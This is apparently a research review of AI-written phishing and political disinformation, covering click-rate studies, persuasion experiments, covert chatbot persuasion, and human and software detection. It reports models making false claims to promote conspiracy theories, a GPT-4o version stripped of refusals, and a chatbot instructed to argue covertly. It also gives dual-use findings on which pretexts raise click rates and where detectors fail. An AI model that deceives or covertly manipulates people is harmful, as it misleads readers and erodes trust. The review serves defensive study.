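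The study had no younger group for comparison, so it doesn't show that older people are especially vulnerable. It also doesn't show whether the chatbots' lures worked better than human ones, because people wrote none of the emails. Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually cautious, since they knew about the study and received several messages close together. Members of a computer club may also know more about email scams than other people their age.

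Eight of the 12 clicks were on the 91 emails written by Meta's model. xAI's Grok got three clicks on 83 emails and Anthropic's Claude got one on 22, while models from DeepSeek and OpenAI got none on 40 and 33 emails respectively. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for the click rate of OpenAI's model reaches 10%, which is above the 9% observed for Meta's. The emails also came from different templates, so a model may have got more clicks because of its pretext.

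### Why do the rates differ so much?

The pretext is probably the most important reason click rates vary. At the US university, GPT-4's lures in a single month had click rates from 4.0% to 25.6%, although the model and the employer were the same. Monthly click rates for the human-written lures there varied even more, from 2.3% in August, when the pretexts were password resets and payment details, to 26.6% in October.

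The apparent sender matters too. The most successful lures at the US university seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor, which requires knowing who works for whom. In Germany, every message came from outside the university. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account can therefore expect a higher click rate than one who has only a list of addresses, even if both use the same model.

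Recipients also had different expectations. The volunteers, who clicked on more than half of the AI emails, had agreed to receive emails from strangers. The German employees had just read a warning, and the US employees knew that their university tested them regularly. Employees at an organisation with no training might click more often than either group of employees, but they would have less reason than the volunteers to welcome an unexpected email.

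The rates also vary because researchers calculated them differently. They divided clicks by messages sent, messages delivered, all participants or only active ones, and in 2023 some participants had two chances to click. For a single group, the rate ranged from 43% to 81% depending on these choices.

The model probably also matters, but these studies don't show how much. The highest rate for automated spear phishing came from a commercial model, and the much lower German rate came from small open-weight ones, but the two experiments also differed in their recipients, warnings and pretexts.

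### Which comparisons hold up?

The table shows the main comparisons within studies as ratios of click rates. A ratio of 1 means the click rates were equal, so if an interval includes 1, it is unclear which lure was better. The intervals account for chance, but not for the other differences listed in the last column.

| Comparison | Click rates | Ratio (95% interval) | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
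| Pipeline's spear phishing and generic phishing, Czybik and colleagues | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) | Pretext and writer |
| Human and pipeline spear phishing, Czybik and colleagues | 24.2% and 10.4% | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.4) | Little, but only one person wrote |
| GPT-4o's and people's generic phishing, Czybik and colleagues | 3.7% and 4.1% | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.3) | Pretext |
| Automated AI and adapted spam, Heiding and colleagues | 54% and 12% | 4.7 (1.5 to 14) | Pretext and personal detail |
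| Automated AI and human experts, Heiding and colleagues | 54% and 54% | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | Personal detail and the link error |
| Team greeting and named greeting, Galiopoulos and colleagues | 25.6% and 20.1% | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.4) | Nothing reported |

The human expert's lead over the pipeline is the most convincing difference between a person and a model, because both worked with the same senders and similar information. However, the comparison involved only one skilled writer and small models that are now old. The pipeline's lead over generic phishing is probably real too, but part of it may come from the pretexts.

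The results that seem to show equality are weaker. In Germany, GPT-4o's generic message could have been anywhere from a third less effective than the password reset to a quarter more effective. Each writer also had only one message, so a different survey or a different password reset could have reversed the order. More recipients would narrow that range, but researchers would need many messages from each writer to solve the second problem.

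A cleaner test would give people and models the same pretext and the same facts, then assign their messages to recipients at random. The 2023 experiment came closest, since all four groups were offered the same gift card. The hand-written email drew clearly more clicks than GPT-4's, but unlike GPT-4's, it had a logo and named the recipient's university. The difference in clicks may therefore be due as much to what the researchers asked the model to include as to how well it wrote.

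## Do fabricated posts change what people believe and share?

Most studies of this question are survey experiments, in which people read a text or talk to a model and then say what they believe. These experiments measure how a text affects people who read it, but they can't show how many people would have come across it on their own. Researchers disagree about how much a text's reach limits the harm.

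### Early evidence from real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which is now dated. The researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They used six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. Participants read articles on two topics and rated the main claims of the other four without reading articles about them, which gave the researchers a control group.

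| What participants had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, with better instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of those articles on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the originals. Much of the gap came from two of GPT-3's 18 articles, which never made the intended claim. Once the researchers removed them, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Better instructions, which a fluent English speaker could write, also closed most of the gap.

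The 52.7% is probably too high. The researchers used the survey answers to pick the best article on each topic, so some of those articles may have scored highest by chance. The originals didn't benefit from this selection, because there was only one per topic.

One of the claims accused the United States of faking reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base. Another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Few participants would have known much about these subjects, so a short article could supply most of what they had ever heard about them. That may be why reading one nearly doubled agreement with the claim. The survey asked for participants' opinions right after they read the article, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

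### Newer models raise belief more than sharing

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual refusals raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.

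The fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026. Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to support the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief | Change in share willing to post in support |
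|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points | +8.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points | +8.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points | +4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points | −20.8 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell. The other three models raised belief considerably, but none of the increases in willingness to post was statistically significant. Arguing against a theory had a much larger effect on posting, cutting the share of participants willing to post in support by 24 points and raising the share willing to post against it by 22. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

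This result may not fully apply to scandal posts. Participants had to write their own posts, which takes more effort than sharing someone else's with one tap. Many of their theories, such as the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, are widely known as conspiracy theories. A new accusation against a politician doesn't have that reputation, so people may be less wary of sharing it.

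Among the three models that mostly followed their instructions, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. In the experiments with GPT-4o, even the most accurate conversations increased belief, because the model could arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Storm-1516's operators do something similar when they build an accusation around a real leak.

After the first experiment, the researchers also used a second conversation to rebut the false claims the model had made, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and dealt with exactly what each person had heard, whereas someone who sees a scandal post may never see a correction.

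Two other studies are less informative. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model's misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had a small model use personal details and invented statistics to debate 33 people. The model had a 51% chance of changing a participant's position, compared with 32% for a fixed argument written by a person. The result doesn't show whether the invented statistics helped, because there were so few participants and only the model debated them live.

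None of these experiments tested a model-written scandal about a named person. The closest examples were the propaganda articles and some of the conspiracy theories, which accused governments. An accusation against an individual could affect readers differently, since they may already like or dislike the person, or may never have heard of them.

### Do better models write more persuasive messages?

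There is only weak evidence that better models write more persuasive single messages, such as posts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size added less than the one before. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models of the time already did almost perfectly.

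Later results fit this pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes UK experiments in which people either read a 200-word message or had a conversation with a model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The published differences imply that both models' messages moved opinion by about 7 points, even though GPT-4.5 was newer. The two models' messages came from separate experiments, so this comparison is rough.

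*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two studies in which a fixed text persuaded people about as well as a conversation did. The benefit of conversation probably depends on how much the model says in its replies and whether those replies address what the person thinks.

### How far can conversation move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and skilled people persuade others in live text conversations. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, most about UK policy, with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate test, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save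 the Children.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A model limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed did no better than coached debaters. A model that writes a short post therefore loses much of what made it persuasive in these conversations.

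All of these participants had agreed to discuss a topic, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a model argues covertly during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation. A control group received neither treatment.

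The researchers measured support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that most people rarely encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, they used this formula:

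effect on recipients = effect on the whole group ÷ extra share who received an argument

On a fuller measure of opinion, the covert instruction had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) across the whole group. It raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on recipients was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between the two.

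The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may have mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on recipients was 0.14, twice the overall estimate but still well below 0.36.

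### Why a post is different from a conversation

A fabricated post is more like the chatbot's covert remarks than an open conversation. It is usually short, and people come across it while doing something else and can scroll past after a few words. A post can't respond to a reader's doubts unless a person or a model replies from the account. The 21-point shift is therefore a poor estimate of a post's effect.

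The 1-point shift isn't a reliable estimate either. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be subtle and chose a policy that people could already have opinions about. A scandal post can be blatant and come with forged documents, and it may allege something the reader has never heard. Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment suggests that such claims can have a large effect on people who read them closely. Readers of a feed also see who posted something and how many others liked it, which neither kind of experiment reproduced.

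### How do AI-generated falsehoods spread?

Most data from real platforms concern images and video. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X displays once people with different views rate it helpful. According to the notes, 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) contained AI-generated content.

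| Attached to the post | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| Video | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Nothing | 12.6% | 30.2% |

On average, the AI-generated posts received 40% more views and 17% more reposts than the others. After the researchers adjusted for topic, media type, follower count and other features, the gaps were 12% for views and 16% for reposts.

These results provide little evidence about text. Only about 760 of the AI-generated posts had no image or video attached, and some of those linked to one elsewhere. The researchers didn't estimate how far text spread on its own. The notes are also a poor way to find model-written text, because users may notice a strange hand in a picture but have little reason to suspect a well-written sentence. If nobody recognised a post as model-written, Drolsbach and colleagues would have counted it as an ordinary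 falsehood.

The AI-generated posts' wider reach may partly result from how posts get notes. Users have less reason to correct a harmless fake, so they may add a note only when it is already popular. A model that the researchers used to rate the posts rated the AI-generated ones harmless more often than the others, so this pattern could make AI-generated content in general look more viral than it is.

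Wide reach also doesn't mean people believed the posts. The same model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. More believable posts tended to get fewer likes and views. Many people may have shared the AI-generated posts because they were funny or striking.

British fact checks of suspected AI content also rarely involve text. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 fact checks of content that may have involved AI, published by the charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026. Almost all concerned video, audio or images, and only two featured text from a chatbot. As on X, fact-checkers may have missed AI text because nothing marked it as AI-generated.

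Of the 112 items, 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought. Many were invented policy announcements, such as a fine for using the heating after 9 p.m., rather than personal scandals. The researchers judged that 66 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. They thought the other 46 could contribute to harms such as abuse, financial loss or unrest. These are judgments of risk, based partly on the effects of similar past claims, not measurements of harm. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the proportions may not hold for AI-generated content in general.

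### Is the limit supply or demand?

If people rarely see or believe most false content, making more of it may have little effect. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that AI can cause more harm by increasing the supply of falsehoods only if it helps liars more than honest writers, the extra falsehoods reach people, and those people are persuaded. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but think the second is the main obstacle, because attention is limited and most people get their news from a few sources they trust.

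They argue that people who consume a lot of false content usually look for it because it supports what they already think. The internet had plenty of such content before language models, and a misleading caption on a real photo often works well enough. More or better-written falsehoods would therefore mostly compete for the same audience. In 2024, Recorded Future found that almost nobody was sharing CopyCop's new AI-written articles, which fits this view.

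*Don't Panic Yet*, the longer paper behind their article, also cites evidence that repetition has limited power. In one experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Repeating a claim can make people more likely to believe it, but this effect disappears when they don't trust the source.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could overcome these limits. They describe swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work together and adapt to people's reactions. Such accounts could enter many communities, write in each one's style, test different versions of a message and keep whatever works. They could also make a fringe claim seem popular by repeating it while posing as independent people. If people judge a claim partly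 by how many others accept it, the accounts could create some of the demand for it.

During a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of how cost and slow human work limited older operations. But it also fits Simon and Altay's view that false content mostly reaches a small group with a strong interest in it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether better-equipped operators could reach everyone else.

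Even if a model can multiply a site's output without making it much less persuasive, as at DCWeekly, volume alone probably wouldn't be enough to change what people believe and share, because the articles still need readers. Tailoring may not help operators much either. Simon and Altay cite research in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and those messages were not part of a longer relationship with the reader.

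The argument about false agreement is harder to dismiss. People usually recognise a political ad as an ad, so the experiment with 754 ads may underestimate the effect of hundreds of posts that seem to come from ordinary users. None of the experiments above tested that effect, and Schroeder and colleagues state their claims conditionally. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes the necessary components as emerging but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

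Both sides are mainly concerned with democracy, which AI could harm without swinging an election. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon warns that AI could steadily erode trust in institutions even if it changes few votes. Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, which wouldn't require persuading the wider public.

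The limits on reach protect private people less, because a false accusation can do serious damage even if only an employer or a few neighbours believe it. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI-generated content could have more influence where little other information exists. Most people who aren't famous are in that situation, since a search for their name may turn up the accusation and almost nothing else.

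## Can readers recognise deceptive text written by a model?

Studies often merge the question of whether a machine wrote a text with the question of whether the text is deceptive. Neither answer determines the other, because people also write frauds and models write plenty of honest text.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | A colleague's note about an invoice | A scammer's own fake invoice |
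| **Written by a model** | A company's payment reminder | A lure from an automated pipeline |

Recognising that a model wrote a message doesn't tell a reader whether it is deceptive, because models also write honest messages. Suppose that one email in 100 is phishing, and that models write 60% of phishing and 40% of honest mail. Even if a reader could always identify the writer, a machine-written email would have a 1.5% chance of being phishing, compared with 0.7% for one written by a person. Neither figure would help the reader much in deciding whether to click.

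Most readers can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025), Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues showed 403 Japanese adults harmless public comments by a person and by seven models available in 2024. The participants did poorly, and they were misled more often and felt more confident when the text came from the more advanced of two OpenAI models. Zaitsu and colleagues also cite a study in which people did better, correctly judging 57% of texts such as news and 78% of social media comments. In the text-message experiment by Francia and colleagues, volunteers did no better than chance.

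Older studies of news and social media had similar results. Kreps and colleagues found in 2022 that people rated text from an early GPT model about as credible as journalists' work. In 2023, Spitale and colleagues found that people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones and were slightly worse at spotting false tweets by GPT-3 than false tweets by people.

### The JudgeGPT studies

JudgeGPT is a website where people rate short news texts on separate scales for origin and truth. Three papers from 2026 use overlapping data from it, so they count as one body of evidence. The largest, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), analysed 2,438 judgments by 504 people. People wrote some of the texts, and seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote the rest.

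Participants recognised 58.4% of the machine-written texts as machine-written and 68.1% of the false texts as false. The table shows how accuracy varied.

| Judgments | Origin correct | Truth correct |
|---|---|---|
| True texts by models | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False texts by models | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| Made within 34 seconds | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Made more slowly | 56.4% | 74.1% |

These figures don't quite fit the overall ones. The faster and slower judgments each make up about half of the total, so overall accuracy for origin should be about 52%, not 58.4%. People judged truth better than origin in every row, and that pattern deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

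They also had some ability to tell true texts from false ones. They called 75.1% of the models' false texts false, but only 34.2% of the true ones, a gap of 41 percentage points. Random guessing would produce a gap of about zero.

The origin scores are harder to interpret because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, according to *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers. Someone who always answered "machine" would have scored about 98%, so a score near 50% mostly reflects how often people chose that answer. The earlier paper found no significant difference between the ratings of human and machine texts. But if its 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human texts, too few to rule out a modest difference.

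Participants may have conflated whether a text was true with whether a model wrote it. They were more likely to recognise model-written text when it was false, perhaps because they took dubious claims as a sign of a machine. If so, a story that sounded accurate would also seem human-written.

Readers who said they were more familiar with fake news weren't consistently better at judging texts. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), which covers 154 people, they were better at judging whether a person or a machine had written a text, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the larger sample of 504 people, they were hardly more accurate, with correlations below 0.12, but they were somewhat more likely to rate texts as machine-written, with a correlation of 0.20.

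The first paper also found GPT-4's text far more human-like than the other models', but the second found similar ratings for all the models it compared.

Fatigue seemed to make participants worse at judging whether news was true, but not at judging whether a person or a model wrote it. Accuracy at spotting false news fell from 71.2% in a participant's first ten judgments to 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30, while accuracy at identifying the writer stayed at about 56%. However, participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so only a minority can have reached the twenty-first, and they may have differed from those who stopped earlier. It is also uncertain whether taking longer helps, because careful people may both read slowly and judge well.

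### Does local knowledge help?

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, November 2025) reports how 89 people, 56 of them South African, judged news about South Africa. The researchers took ten true stories from South African outlets and had GPT-4o rewrite each with invented claims about a key figure. In one rewritten story, unnamed insiders attributed a police commissioner's corruption allegations to a personal grudge.

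Participants rated all 20 stories from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The researchers report how far the ratings were from the ideal answer, which gives these averages:

| Readers | True stories | Altered stories |
|---|---|---|
| South African | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| From other countries | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the altered stories slightly more believable than the true ones. Anyone who answered 3 every time would have been two points from the ideal on average, slightly closer than either group was.

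Schlippe and colleagues conclude that South Africans were better at recognising true news and worse at recognising fake news. Judging by the averages, this may simply be because South Africans trusted all the stories more, as the researchers also suggest. Local knowledge may have helped a little, since altered stories outscored true ones by less among South Africans (0.08 points, compared with 0.27), but the sample was small and most participants were under 25.

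The reasons participants gave also suggest that local knowledge was unreliable. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic equally often for correct and incorrect judgments. Readers from other countries relied more on writing quality, which they cited more often when they were wrong. Their most useful cue was whether the story made logical sense, which they cited in 20.0% of correct judgments and 11.7% of incorrect ones.

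The task was unusually hard because each altered story kept much of a true one. A reader who knew the real events could recognise most of the details and still miss what was invented. This may be why these readers did worse at judging truth than JudgeGPT's readers, though the two studies also used different texts and scales.

### Sorting phishing from real mail

The most recent test of phishing recognition, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026), used a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to draft matched pairs of phishing and harmless emails for an invented energy company. The researchers reviewed and edited the emails. Because the model had drafted both kinds, recognising its style would not have helped anyone tell them apart.

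Thirty people completed a short training module, then sorted the emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the harmless ones. This shows that people can often recognise model-written phishing when they have just been trained and are looking for it.

These results would be less reassuring in a real inbox. Nearly half of the emails in the test were phishing. If only ten in 1,000 were phishing, people with the same accuracy would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 111 harmless messages. Real mail can also be ambiguous, but the researchers excluded 23 of the 169 emails from the analysis, mostly because they were ambiguous or contained unintended errors.

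Participants relied on visible warning signs. The researchers counted six, including urgent language, an external sender and a request for personal information. Each additional sign raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46% but lowered the odds of correctly accepting a harmless one by 32%. Readers could therefore miss a lure with few of these signs and mistake a supplier's honest but urgent request for fraud.

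People did much worse in a user study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues. The 70 participants saw either spear phishing emails written by a model or real phishing emails from an industry database, in both cases mixed with harmless emails. They rated how suspicious each email was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Phishing | Harmless mail |
|---|---|---|
| Saw model-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

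The model-written lures seemed less suspicious than the harmless messages, but the comparison favoured the lures in several ways. The researchers had removed the links, which are often the best evidence of fraud. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, a company that collapsed in 2001, and may have seemed odd to modern readers. The real phishing came from a database of reported attacks, so it probably included few lures that nobody had noticed. The spear phishing wasn't written for the participants, so they couldn't spot a wrong personal detail.

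People can also improve a model's lures. In a training experiment reported in *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition* (Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), users had more difficulty with emails written jointly by people and GPT-4.

### Why spelling mistakes no longer help

Spelling mistakes were once a useful warning because they were more common in phishing than in professional mail. The value of any such cue depends on a ratio:

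frequency in deceptive messages ÷ frequency in honest messages

If mistakes appear in 30% of phishing emails and 3% of legitimate ones, seeing a mistake multiplies the odds that an email is phishing by ten. If mistakes are equally common in both, seeing one doesn't change the odds.

Language models make writing errors a weaker sign of phishing because they write clean prose by default. Research reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that model-written phishing has fewer spelling and grammar errors, and vocabulary and sentence lengths closer to those of real business mail. Busy colleagues still make typing errors, so a mistake may now be as likely in an honest message as in a fraudulent one. The bigger danger is that readers who learned to look for mistakes will take clean writing as a sign of safety.

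Other cues in the wording are similarly weak, because an attacker can ask the model for a calmer tone or a personal greeting. Teaching readers a different type of cue may not work any better. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom nearly 3,000 answered a follow-up survey. Preliminary survey results show no difference in clicking between the types.

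### Does training help?

The largest recent trials found little benefit from ordinary workplace training, though none was designed to test model-written lures. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 staff of a healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Staff who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error message if they were in the control group.

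Training lowered the average failure rate by only about 2%, and how recently staff had taken their annual security course made no clear difference. Failure rates varied more by lure, from 1.8% for an Outlook password update to 30.8% for a supposed change to the holiday policy, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

One reason is that few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but people willing to finish an exercise may already be more careful.

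In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave staff at a financial technology firm a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training before a simulated phishing attack. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicks or reports among the 12,511 participants. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

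The difficulty of the lure had a clearer effect. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures and 15.0% of the hard ones, which had few visible errors and fitted the recipient's work. Language models make hard lures cheaper to produce.

The design of the training page may matter more than its length. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one simulated lure raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, even though the click led to a training page. Pages that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or explained how to report a message, largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. The data end in February 2020 and the university didn't assign the pages at random, so these differences are less certain than the trial results.

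A reminder may provide much of the benefit of training. Ho and colleagues describe a trial by Lain and colleagues in which emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training.

Training aimed at AI-written phishing has been tested only in small studies. In a pilot described in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people who took a customised course improved their quiz scores by 20–25%, more than those who took a commercial course. But the participants all came from a university, and a quiz doesn't show how people respond to a lure they aren't expecting.

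### Checks outside the text

Readers can still check things that the writer of a message doesn't control. If a message asks for money or information, they can contact the supposed sender through a phone number or address they already have. The contact details in the message may lead to a scammer. An attacker may also have taken over a colleague's email account, so a phone call or a conversation in person is safer than a reply.

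When a message concerns an account, readers can open the service from their own bookmark instead of following the link. A password manager can provide a similar check automatically by offering a saved password only on the website address it belongs to. HR Dive reports that the hospital trial's researchers recommend password managers along with two-factor authentication. With a second factor, a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in, though a fake site can also collect a one-time code and use it immediately. Physical security keys avoid this problem because they respond only to the real site.

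Reporting a suspicious message can protect people who don't notice anything wrong, if a security team acts quickly on the first report and removes the message from other inboxes. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, someone reported the lure before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the combinations of lure and training group.

Readers can check a scandal post by visiting the named newspaper's own website to see whether it published the story. In the Macron case, this would have led them away from the cloned site. Finding the story in many places is weaker evidence, since all of them may have copied one source. A quick search can confirm the true parts of an altered story without exposing the invented part. The South African readers said they had checked other news almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so it is important to check the accusation itself, not just the event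 around it.

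## Can software detect deceptive text written by a model?

Software can check what a text says, look for signs that a model wrote it, or examine signals outside the text, such as the sender, the links and the account's behaviour. Commercial email filters usually combine several of these methods.

| What the detector looks for | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing or falsehood | Wording, claims and requests | Honest messages can contain the same ones |
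| Machine authorship | How closely the style resembles a model's | Models also write honest text |
| Signals outside the text | Sender, links, timing and account behaviour | A new sender or account has little history |

### A comparison of ten phishing detectors

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors on messages written by people and by models. Five of the detectors came from academic research and five from industry, including the open-source spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. The researchers ran each detector as released, without further training.

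The detectors were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the counts of all four possible outcomes: phishing caught (TP), phishing missed (FN), harmless messages accepted (TN) and harmless messages flagged (FP).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. When most messages are harmless, a detector that flags almost nothing can get high accuracy but not a high MCC.

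Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written messages. The best one, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. In a test with equal numbers of phishing and harmless messages, and equal error rates on both, that would be a drop in accuracy from 89% to 76%. The table shows five of the ten detectors.

| Detector | MCC on human-written messages | MCC on model-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
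| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Nine of the ten detectors declined, but by different amounts. Some already performed so poorly on human-written messages that their scores could not fall much further. PiMRef's score, for example, fell only from 0.083 to 0.076.

Chen and colleagues also warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writer. The messages came from different public datasets, which can differ in many ways besides authorship, including how accurately people labelled the messages. The detectors also lacked some of the signals they would have in a working mail system.

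In two further tests with tighter controls, the detectors' success depended on which version of a message they saw and which model wrote it. The first test used three rewritten versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, and SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 on one version and 0.46 on another. In the second, several models wrote phishing messages from the same instructions. On one model's messages, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. But both had an MCC of about 0.20, so XGBoost must also have flagged a large share of the harmless messages.

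A detector that does well on one model's phishing may therefore do badly on another's, and developers need to test it on several.

### Why older detectors lose ground

Many detectors were trained on phishing that looked quite different from ordinary email. Model-written phishing is closer to legitimate email, as *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) also found, so a detector has fewer differences to detect.

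Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhishSigma++*, argue that most detectors rely too much on wording, which an attacker can change freely. Such detectors do well on clean test data but much worse on altered text. The researchers instead look at how the people, organisations, addresses and other items in a message relate to each other, because the purpose of the attack limits how these relationships can vary. For example, a thief who wants a bank password can word the request in many ways but still has to direct the victim somewhere other than the bank.

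Detectors can also look for manipulation instead of particular words. Chen and colleagues describe a classifier that Nahmias and colleagues trained only on older phishing and harmless emails, using a language model's answers to questions about signs of social engineering. This training also helped it recognise spear phishing written by models. However, models add many of the same persuasion cues to honest messages, so a detector that relies on those cues could produce more false alarms as people use models to write ordinary mail.

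### How many alarms would be real?

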